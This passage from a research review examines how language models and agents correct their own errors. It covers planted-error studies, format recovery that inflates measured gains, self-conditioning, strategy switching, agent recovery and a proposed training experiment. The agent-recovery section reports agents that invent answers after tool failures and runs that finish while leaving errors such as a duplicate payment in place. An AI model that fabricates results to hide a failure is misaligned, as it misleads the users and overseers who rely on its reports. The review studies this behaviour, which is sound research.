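| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 700 | 940 |
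| Slips corrected | 100 of 200 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Misunderstandings corrected | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All errors corrected | 110 of 300 (37%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Right at the end | 810 | 957 |

The weaker model's overall correction rate is higher because two thirds of its errors are slips, which are easy to fix. The stronger model makes few slips, so its correction rate mostly reflects harder errors. The stronger model still finishes with 147 more correct answers.

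Li's detection results also need careful interpretation. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions and Claude only 10%, yet they corrected similar shares. Claude may have fixed many errors by solving the problems again without recognising the errors. GPT-3.5 may have tended to call any solution incorrect. The test included no correct solutions, so it could not measure false alarms.

### The same errors in different models

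Giving every model the same errors removes this difference in difficulty. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models. Llama 3.1 405B introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, into the first 100 tokens of a solution. Each model then continued from its own altered opening in one condition, and from the same openings as the other models in another. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

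| Model | No added error | Error in its own opening | Error in a shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

With shared errors, the larger models generally recovered more often, the opposite of Li's pattern. With errors in their own openings, accuracy fell by an average of 78 points in the three smallest models and 45 points in the next three. (The paper's text gives 41.7 for the second group, but its table implies 45.)

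Training also made a large difference. QwQ, a reasoning model, recovered from errors in its own openings more often than two models with more than twice as many parameters. It did much worse than either with the shared openings. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's error checking depends on text in its usual style. They compared models from different families, so they note that a firm conclusion about size would require testing several sizes from the same family.

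Recovery rates also depend heavily on the test. Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of GSM8K problems after an error in the opening of its own solution, but the smaller Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 96% of the time in Jia and Mu's experiment, which also altered steps in GSM8K solutions. The two studies introduced errors at different points and in different ways. Because results differ this much between tests, researchers can compare model sizes only within a single test.

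Other evidence suggests that training can matter more than size. Tsui describes the self-correction blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes. It was smaller in Llama 3.3-70B than in Llama 3.1-8B, but fine-tuning the 8B model on a few thousand reasoning traces made its blind spot much smaller than the 70B model's.

A model's family may also affect whether its corrections are visible. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the traces of R1 and Qwen3 models. On school arithmetic, R1 models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% they reached the right answer while leaving the error in the trace. This hidden recovery persisted across model sizes. Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases. Researchers who count only visible corrections could therefore mistake a difference between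 families for an effect of size.

### Format repairs that look like corrections

If a response reaches its length limit before stating an answer, the grading program marks it wrong. When the model tries again and finishes with the correct answer, the change looks like a correction even if the reasoning is the same.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these effects. Their models answered a question and then reviewed the answer up to twice. The researchers divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

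Total change = content change + format recovery − format loss

The content change covers questions where the program could read both the first and the final answer, and equals the share corrected minus the share spoiled. Format recovery is the share of questions where the program could read only the final answer and that answer was right. Format loss is the share where it could read only the first answer and that answer was right. The table gives the results on MMLU, in percentage points.

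| Model | Total change | Content change | Format recovery | Format loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +2.0 | −2.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The total change rises with every increase in the size of the Qwen models, but almost all of the apparent gain in self-correction comes from format recovery. The two smaller models changed more readable answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, while the two larger models left nearly all of their readable answers unchanged.

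Format can also make reviewing look harmful. With an earlier set of prompts, reviews often ran out of space before giving an answer, and Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.8 points. After the researchers repaired the prompts, accuracy rose by 1.0 point instead, and format accounted for nearly all of both changes.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues kept the text the models had written and forced them to add a readable answer. Across eight model-task combinations with many unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the content change. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-9B's gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining gain could include real corrections on questions where the first answer had been unreadable, or the forced continuation may have given the model another chance to answer.

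One exception was TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, where reviews produced small but real improvements. The comparison of small and larger models covers only four Qwen checkpoints, one of each size, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating the difference as a scaling law.

The study found no content change overall in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, although their total accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points. But between 22% and 49% of first answers were unreadable, so this result excludes many of the questions. The study tested reviews that followed an instruction, with the Qwen models' thinking mode turned off, so it provides little evidence about spontaneous corrections within a reasoning trace.

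Format recovery could also explain part of the benefit that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found from telling Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider, since a 750-token limit may have cut off some first attempts. Prompts and sampling settings can also complicate size comparisons. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, found that asking a model to "find problems" could lead it to abandon a correct answer. Higher temperatures harmed GPT-3.5's self-correction but affected GPT-4 less, so the same setting can disadvantage one model more than another.

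### Errors that lead to more errors

An uncorrected mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

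If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no errors is:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore let a model complete many more steps without an error, and in the experiment larger models did sustain the task for more turns. But even Qwen3-32B, which was nearly perfect on the first step, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. Its average accuracy per step over those turns must have been only about 95%, so it became less accurate as the task continued.

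Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the proportion of errors rose, accuracy fell in models of every size, including these. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, which makes another mistake likely after a history full of them.

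Qwen3 models with thinking enabled resisted self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them favour a correct result over a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their traces did not refer back to earlier answers and the history did not include earlier traces. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which supports the second explanation. Prompting those models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

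A model can resist self-conditioning without correcting an error. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, even if the starting total was wrong. The thinking models also faced errors in their earlier answers, not in the trace they were writing. The experiment therefore did not test self-correction within one solution, which requires overcoming errors in the current trace.

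### Which claims about scale survive

The best-supported claim is that, within a model family, more pretraining compute improves recovery from planted errors when something prompts the model to reconsider. Recovery improved across the OLMo 2 pretraining checkpoints, and Silver and colleagues' results are consistent with the claim. There is also some evidence, from a few model sizes, that larger models judge finished answers better and change fewer right answers to wrong ones when they review them. Ring-Zero supports the claim that a larger model learns more per RL step, but only for one pair of models and not for equal amounts of compute.

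The evidence does not support the claims that a large enough model will check its work spontaneously or that larger models necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. Sinha and colleagues found that size alone does not protect a model from being influenced by its earlier mistakes.

What a model is trained to do may matter as well as how much it is trained. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) used RL to train a model to verify solutions to competitive programming problems before training it to write them. Its accuracy reached about 0.38, compared with 0.33 for a model trained only to write solutions, when both averaged around 70,000 tokens per response. The paper suggests that the first model had become better at evaluating its own work. However, the verification training was additional, so the comparison does not show that it is a better use of the same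 amount of computation.

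## Changing strategy and adjusting effort

A model can also get past an error, or avoid it, without repairing the faulty step. Strategic adaptation means changing the method of solution, or the effort spent, in response to the problem or to a lack of progress. The earlier counting problem (multiples of 2 or 5 up to 100) shows how this differs from repair:

- **Repairing a step:** the model reaches 70, then subtracts the ten numbers it counted twice.
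- **Switching method:** it starts listing the numbers one by one, finds this slow and looks at last digits instead. Six of the ten possible digits (0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8) qualify, so the answer is 60.
- **Choosing a method at the outset:** it uses last digits from the beginning.
- **Deciding how long to think:** after reaching 60, it either stops or confirms the answer another way.

"Wait" could introduce the repair, the switch or the extra check, so a count of revision markers mixes all three.

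### Learning which method suits a problem

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied how a model chooses a method, using a task where they controlled which methods the model had learned. The problems use the numbers 0 to 10, disguised as arbitrary symbols, and arithmetic that wraps around after 10. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number.

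Working forward through the operations suits evaluation problems, and working backward from the result suits inversion problems. The model can solve both types with either method, but the less suitable one requires it to build and solve an equation.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five operations. One copy was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of the two for both types of problem. They then applied GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

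| Solutions used in fine-tuning | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Mixed | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Within about 40 steps, the mixed model learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The other two models each made almost no progress on the problem type that didn't suit their method. RL also made the backward method more reliable, but only when the training problems were harder than the fine-tuning problems. After RL on problems with two to five operations, the backward-only model's accuracy on the longer inversion problems fell to 25.6%.

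The copies differed only in their fine-tuning solutions, and the researchers repeated each experiment three times, so the results are good evidence that earlier training determines which methods RL can choose between. But the wording of each problem reveals its type, so the model can choose a method before it starts solving. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether RL teaches a model to notice that its method is failing.

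### How a skewed problem set resembles amplification

The researchers also trained the mixed model on sets with 75% or 90% evaluation problems. Accuracy again became nearly perfect, and the share of forward solutions rose to match the share of evaluation problems.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 problems are evaluation problems and the rest are inversion problems. Before RL, the mixed model works forward on about 500 of the 1,000, regardless of type. Once it learns to match the method to the problem type, it works forward on the 900 evaluation problems. Someone who counted only forward solutions would conclude that RL had amplified forward reasoning in general, although the model had stopped using it on inversion problems. With equal numbers of each type, the count would stay at about 500, so the change would not show up in it.

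Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that reports of growing backtracking may have a similar explanation. If backtracking helps on hard problems and the training set contains mostly hard problems, total backtracking will rise even if the model learns to backtrack only where it helps. Their task involved no backtracking, so this is an analogy. Testing it would require counting backtracking separately on problems where it helps and problems where it doesn't. Kou and colleagues made a similar separation for single steps in their injected-error test, and the growth in "wait" after zero-RL was mostly selective.

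### New methods and planning phrases

*Select and Improve* found no new methods emerging during RL, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did find them in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They had Qwen3-4B simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical operations. After GRPO, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find valid shortcuts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. In a smaller system with known pretraining data, new strategies emerged only if pretraining had already organised basic skills into procedures that RL could compress. The two studies are compatible if RL can combine and shorten existing procedures but can't supply missing ones.

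RL may also narrow the range of methods a model uses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared 16 responses per question from Qwen3-14B-Base and a version trained with RL on mathematics. The trained model used fewer distinct methods per question, but some of its methods did not appear in the base model's responses. Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model could not use those methods. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that prompting models to try alternative strategies during RL reduced this narrowing and gave better results than ordinary GRPO.

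In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked planning phrases of three to five words, such as "let's try a different approach", that recurred across many solutions. Early in RL, models mainly became more confident in routine steps such as calculations. The variety of planning phrases then grew, along with response length and accuracy. The researchers conclude that better planning caused the later gains in accuracy, but this part of their evidence is a correlation, and longer responses have more room for different phrases. More varied phrases also don't imply more varied methods, because a model could use many kinds of planning phrase in each solution while using fewer methods overall.

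### Switching too soon

Whether a model should switch methods after a failure depends on how well it chose its first method. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which each method has a fixed chance of success. Switching helps when a failure suggests that the current method is worse than the alternatives.

A model that learns to choose the better method first has less to gain from switching after a failure. Suppose one method works 60% of the time and another 20%, and a model tries each equally often. After a failure, the chance that it used the weaker method is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. A second attempt succeeds 47% of the time if the model switches and 33% if it doesn't. If the model instead picks the better method 90% of the time, most failures come from that method, and a second attempt succeeds 27% of the time with a switch and 53% without one.

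*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how RL changes whether models switch strategies after a failure, using models trained on a controlled corpus. Before RL, the models switched at about the same rate as in their training data. RL made them switch more where switching helped and less where it didn't. But when switches were rare in the corpus, RL made them even rarer. RL can have the same effect on re-checks that the base model seldom writes.

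Reasoning models can also abandon a good approach too early, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls underthinking. It found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 switched approach more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Problem difficulty could explain much of this difference, as it did for reasoning shifts. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 switched 1.45 times per 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 3.41 times on the hardest.

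Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tested the effect of switching between lines of reasoning by training a model against it. They found switches by looking for phrases such as "alternatively" and jumps in the model's uncertainty. They then made the model continue each abandoned line of reasoning while suppressing words such as "wait" and "but". When the continuation reached the right answer, they trained the model to prefer it over the original switch.

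Across four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points, while responses became 19% to 35% shorter. Qwen3-8B gained the most, mainly in programming, where its accuracy rose by 11.4 points. Suppressing "wait" and similar words at test time alone raised its programming accuracy by 8.5 points.

All the training pairs favoured persistence, so the models could have learned to stick with bad approaches. To check this, the researchers had the models continue from a wrong first approach. Although training had reduced switching, the models recovered more often than before. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 26.6% of cases, up from 23.5%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 20.3%, up from 13.2%.

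The results also depended on the training method. Before training, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 27.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same continuations shortened its responses but lowered its accuracy to 20.8%, while the researchers' preference training raised accuracy to 30.8%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs did not shorten responses on that test, probably because its loss is sensitive to differences in length.

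### Longer answers to easy problems

A model that adjusted its effort well would write short answers to problems it finds easy. Tang and colleagues found that Ring-Zero's answers kept getting longer during training, even on easy problems it solved at the first attempt. They call this length inertia and attribute it to the token-level loss, which favours longer answers. But an easy problem provides no training signal for GRPO if every sampled solution earns the same reward, so much of the growth probably carried over from harder problems, where longer answers earned more rewards.

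The trillion-parameter model needed a further stage of RL before its depth of reasoning could be controlled. The researchers divided the training problems into three levels of difficulty, each with its own length limit and system prompt (an instruction placed before the problem). The table shows the results, with the average of seven mathematics benchmarks in the last column. HMMT is another high-school competition.

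| Mode | Length limit in training | Average tokens used | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 16,000 | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| High | 64,000 | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| Before this stage | – | – | 93.2% | 81.0% | 88.2% |

The medium mode used 39% as many tokens as the high mode and scored only 2.8 points lower on average. With the same extension of the context window at test time, the high mode scored 2.6 points lower than the model had before this stage. Tang and colleagues blame the drop on a shortage of good training data with very long reasoning, and on interference from training on the shorter modes at the same time. They did not test either explanation, for example by continuing to train a copy on the high mode alone.

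The system prompt selects the mode, so the user decides how much effort the model spends. The averages don't show whether the model also writes more on harder problems within a mode.

The model sometimes abandoned its reasoning and guessed when it neared what appeared to be its length limit, a behavior Tang and colleagues call context anxiety. In one trace about counting triangles in a grid, it mentions "the time I've invested" and makes an educated guess. The reward encourages this because a guess may be right, while an unfinished response receives no reward. The model is adjusting its effort to a constraint without correcting an error.

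### Recovery from failed actions

Agents are models that act through tools, for example by editing files or changing a customer's account. Their mistakes can have lasting effects, so an agent may have to undo an action as well as change its plan.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9%.

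*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for more recent models. The researchers restarted each agent at various points after one of its own mistakes, with or without a hint.

| Agent | Tasks completed from a clean start | Recovery without a hint | Told that an error occurred | Told where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
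| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

The difference between the studies comes partly from which errors they included. Hu and colleagues used only failed attempts in which the agent never undid its mistake, whereas Duan and colleagues also counted errors that agents quickly fixed. They also required the agent to complete the whole task.

Knowing where the error was helped more than knowing that one existed, but most attempts still failed. When the agents restarted immediately after a mistake, most unaided recoveries were from slips such as misclicks, and none were from planning errors. No agent recovered unaided 25 steps after a mistake. By then, the screenshot showing the mistake was no longer among the 20 the agent could see.

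*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gave 12 models the same errors, most of which other models had made. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors unaided and fully recovered in 16% of cases, which also required finishing the task and, where there was a user, disclosing the error. With a specific repair plan, it corrected 43% and fully recovered in 27% of cases. These rates include errors with no known fix. Across all the models, telling them that an error had occurred, or where, left the correction rate at about 2%, while giving them a repair plan raised it to 11%.

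Some agents may have recovery skills that they seldom use. In *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), computer-use agents rarely returned to an earlier working state by themselves. Recovery succeeded more than ten times as often when the researchers explicitly set it as the goal. This resembles the effect of adding "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, although the computer-use agents also received a description of the state to restore.

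Agents can give up too easily or persist too long with one approach. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes agents that abandoned a task after a temporary tool error instead of retrying. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that agents assigned to train other models rarely changed their approach. They tried an alternative strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments (2.1%).

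An agent can also hide a failure by inventing a result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, caused tool failures in 2,100 runs with four agents. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently made up an answer in 6% to 26%. Written reasoning reduced fabrication in this setting, since removing it increased fabrication by 8.3 percentage points.

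### Training agents to recover

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from examples of recovery than from examples of success. They collected failures from six agents and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B try to recover from them with hints. When Qwen failed, a stronger model supplied a recovery. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned Qwen on 8,577 successful recoveries. They trained another copy on an equal number of tokens from error-free attempts.

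| Fine-tuning data | Tasks completed from a clean start | Recovery from the original model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Error-free attempts | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| Recoveries | 24.5% | 10.33% |

Imitation can therefore teach a model to recover from real errors, which it did not do in Qiu and Agarwal's smaller pilot on mathematics. Agents may have an advantage because they can see on the screen that something is wrong. The stronger model supplied about a fifth of the recoveries, so some of the gain may come from that model's skill rather than from the recovery examples as such. The trained model still never recovered when it restarted 20 or more steps after the mistake.

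### Adaptation without correction

These experiments isolate some training choices better than others. *Select and Improve* varied the methods in the fine-tuning data and the difficulty of the RL problems but kept the same starting model. Peng and colleagues compared training objectives on the same continuations, and Hu and colleagues compared recoveries with error-free attempts. The evidence on Ring-Zero's three modes is weaker because Tang and colleagues did not compare them with an equally long run without difficulty levels.

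The results also show that strategic adaptation and self-correction can occur separately. The mixed model in *Select and Improve* raised its overall accuracy from 47.0% to 95.7% mainly by choosing suitable methods, without being trained to repair mistakes. Among Hu and colleagues' six agents, those that completed more tasks generally recovered more often as well (a rank correlation of 0.89), but training on error-free attempts improved task completion without improving recovery.

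Agents can also succeed without fixing their mistakes. In one of Dokme and colleagues' sets of tasks, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In Duan and colleagues' study, 172 of the 725 recoveries showed no identifiable sign that the agent had recognised its error.

A trace from Ring-Zero shows the same separation within a single solution. In the problem, a bride standing at a church entrance receives ten red and ten white roses in random order, stepping towards the church for each red rose and away for each white one. The model first states that she enters only if she gets ten steps ahead. It later switches to a formula for the chance that she is ever at least one step ahead, and correctly answers 10/11. In the parts of the trace that Tang and colleagues print, the model never corrects its first statement.

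## Controlled comparisons that would establish causes

Most evidence about the origin of self-correction comes from finished models, or from experiments that vary one stage of training and take the rest from an existing model. Neither shows how the stages combine. A few research groups have trained small models from scratch and controlled every stage, but they mainly measured whether the models solved problems rather than whether they corrected their own errors.

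### Why released models are hard to compare

Many developers don't disclose their training data. Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through 120 checkpoints and finished models, including four whose developers had not released a base model. All four write the word, but outsiders can't tell at which training stage the models learned it.

A released base model may also have learned to re-check its work before any post-training. SmolLM3-3B's base model, whose pretraining data included reasoning data, writes "wait" 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. If such a model re-checks its work after RL, the RL may have contributed little to that behavior.

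Training recipes can also differ between models in the same family. In the Qwen3.5 models, post-training made "wait" less common at 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and more common at 4 and 9 billion. Model size could explain this pattern, but so could different post-training at each size. Most developers also train each model only once.

Selecting models by final accuracy can create a misleading correlation. Suppose a developer trains 100 models. Half make good first attempts, half re-check well, and the two strengths are unrelated, so each combination occurs 25 times. The developer discards the 25 models with neither strength. Among the remaining 75, only half of the models with good first attempts re-check well, while all of those with poor first attempts do. Someone who saw only these 75 might conclude that better first attempts make a model worse at re-checking.

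### Pipelines built from scratch

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids undisclosed training data by using only data generated for its experiments. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program compared every step of a solution with the correct one, so a right answer reached by wrong steps did not count as correct.

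In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO then used 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, RL improved accuracy on a single attempt but not the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On harder problems, RL raised that share by up to 42 percentage points when the RL training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations.

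Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, for example a school instead of a zoo. Half of the RL problems used this second setting. When it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the models' skills to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The result fits the idea that RL can amplify a behaviour only if it is already present, but the researchers varied the setting of the problems, not examples of correction. Their step-by-step check could be adapted to record wrong values that a later line replaces.

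Other researchers can reuse this pipeline. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) held model size and GRPO settings constant and varied only the difficulty of the post-training problems.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects later gains from RL. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on traces of possible continuations and trained them on puzzles with GRPO, rewarding them only when every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL (a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude, depending on the amount of RL). Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL (a correlation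 of 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count).

On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already preferred. We cannot tell from the traces whether training created backtracking, because the researchers built every fine-tuning trace by exploring a tree of moves and returning to earlier positions.

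The researchers repeated the study in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. However, 30% of the pretraining text came from the mid-training data for Olmo 3, which includes examples of backtracking. The later checkpoints had therefore been trained on more mathematics and more backtracking, and either could have helped. All the checkpoints also came from one main training run.

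In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the boundaries between training stages. Their algorithm treats RL as training on the model's own correct solutions, so a single batch can mix these with ordinary text. If one of four sampled solutions is correct, it gets a weight of 4 and the others get 0. If two are correct, each gets a weight of 2.

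Researchers trained versions of a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of general text and a fixed set of 510 million tokens of solved puzzles. Before RL, the usual sequence of stages gave higher accuracy on the standard puzzles. After RL, the best mixed models were more accurate on both the standard puzzles and larger ones. The comparison somewhat favours mixing, because the researchers tried five mixtures during pretraining and several more during RL, but only six staged versions. Each RL result is the average of two training runs with different random seeds.

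In another experiment with a 0.76-billion-parameter model and real text, mixing mid-training data into RL barely changed accuracy in mathematics but preserved more of what the model had learned earlier. Mixing in this data might also stop RL from erasing a habit of re-checking, though the researchers did not test this.

The closest existing experiment to a full comparison of stages is much larger. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. They added no reasoning data to one model's training text, and used a different reasoning dataset for 20% of the text in each of the others. They then fine-tuned all four on several datasets. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without added reasoning data raised its average score to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained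 with it.

They applied RL to only two of the models. The one pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9, and the one with the broadest reasoning data averaged 56.7. These scores measure accuracy, and the reasoning data contained much besides corrections, so the experiment does not show whether corrections caused the difference.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary examples of correction at two stages, change the RL recipe, and repeat everything at several sizes.

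| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Solutions with corrections; placebo solutions |
| Fine-tuning data | Solutions with corrections; placebo solutions |
| RL recipe | Ordinary GRPO; GRPO that ignores wrong solutions |
| Parameters | 100 million; 400 million; 1.6 billion |
| Seed | Three, each covering the whole pipeline |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 final models. Later stages can branch from shared checkpoints, so the experiment needs 18 pretraining runs, 36 fine-tuning runs and 72 RL runs. Testing each model before and after RL shows what RL added, so the experiment doesn't need separate models that skip RL.

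Comparing the two RL recipes would test whether RL teaches self-correction by penalising bad decisions. In the earlier counting example, the second recipe would raise the three negative advantages to zero. It would still reinforce the repair but would no longer directly penalise stopping at 70.

The models could train on synthetic arithmetic problems, like those of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, and on logic puzzles. Only the arithmetic data should include corrections, and every model should see the same error-free puzzle solutions. If models trained on corrections also repair more errors in puzzles than models trained without them, they have learned something more general than how to fix arithmetic.

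### Matching the data and the computation

Adding corrective traces to a training set of fixed size means removing other text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in a one-layer transformer in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. A mixture of single facts and multi-step traces worked better than either alone, and longer traces generally needed a larger share of single facts. An experiment that replaced web pages with corrections would therefore test the effects of adding corrections and removing web pages together.

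The error-free and corrective versions of the data should contain the same problems, at the same length and in the same proportion. In the pretraining experiments of Ye and colleagues, the corrective data covered fewer problems. They also kept the learning rate that worked best for error-free data, which may have put the corrective data at a disadvantage. A new experiment should tune the learning rate equally for both.

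Qiu and Agarwal provide a useful example of a controlled comparison for fine-tuning. In one control, they trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to continue the same erroneous partial solutions in the same order. The target continuations were matched in length example by example, so only their content differed.

The placebo separates learning to correct errors from learning to write a revision marker. A corrective solution to the counting problem might read, "50 and 20 make 70. Wait, ten numbers are in both lists, so the answer is 60." Its placebo might read, "50 and 20 make 70, less the ten in both lists. Wait, so the answer is 60." Both contain the marker, but it follows an error only in the first. The placebo could do harm by teaching models to write "wait" after correct steps. A few extra runs at the smallest size would show whether it does, using a neutral opener such as the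 "Next," that Kou and colleagues used.

Equal numbers of RL steps do not guarantee equal computation, because models that re-check write longer responses. Zhang, Neubig and Yue convert RL into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens:

T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of solutions sampled for each, and L is the length of a solution. The factor of 5/3 is the ratio of the computation for an RL token to that for an ordinary training token. If one pass through the network takes 1 unit, an ordinary training token takes 3 units and an RL token takes 5: 1 to generate it, 1 to score it with a reference copy and 3 to train on it. They set L to 2,048 throughout. The new experiment should use the measured length and compare the models both after equal steps and after equal computation.

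### What to measure

Researchers should report how often the model corrected itself before each training stage. If they find no corrections in n independent solutions, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. They would need about 30,000 solutions with no corrections to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

Researchers should test every model on the same set of injected and natural errors, pooled from all versions of the models. The main outcome should be the share of natural errors that the model repairs, reported beside the share of correct steps it makes incorrect. They should also measure the repairs that models make unprompted while solving problems.

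Researchers should choose the outcome measure and the final checkpoint before training begins. *What Broke &amp; Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on RL experiments, describes a comparison of training methods in which the winner depended on the measure. One method led in validation accuracy at step 40 and another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, so choosing the measure afterwards would have let the researcher choose the winner.

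### More test problems cannot replace more training runs

Testing a model on more problems gives a better estimate of that model's repair rate, but not of how much the rate would change if the researchers trained the model again.

Suppose repair rates vary between runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (σ = 0.05), the value Verma uses for accuracy. If each group has n runs, tested on m independent errors, and the average repair rate is p, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

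SE = √(2[σ² + p(1 − p)/m] / n)

With a repair rate of 50%, the formula gives:

| Runs per group | Test errors per run | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 4.5 |
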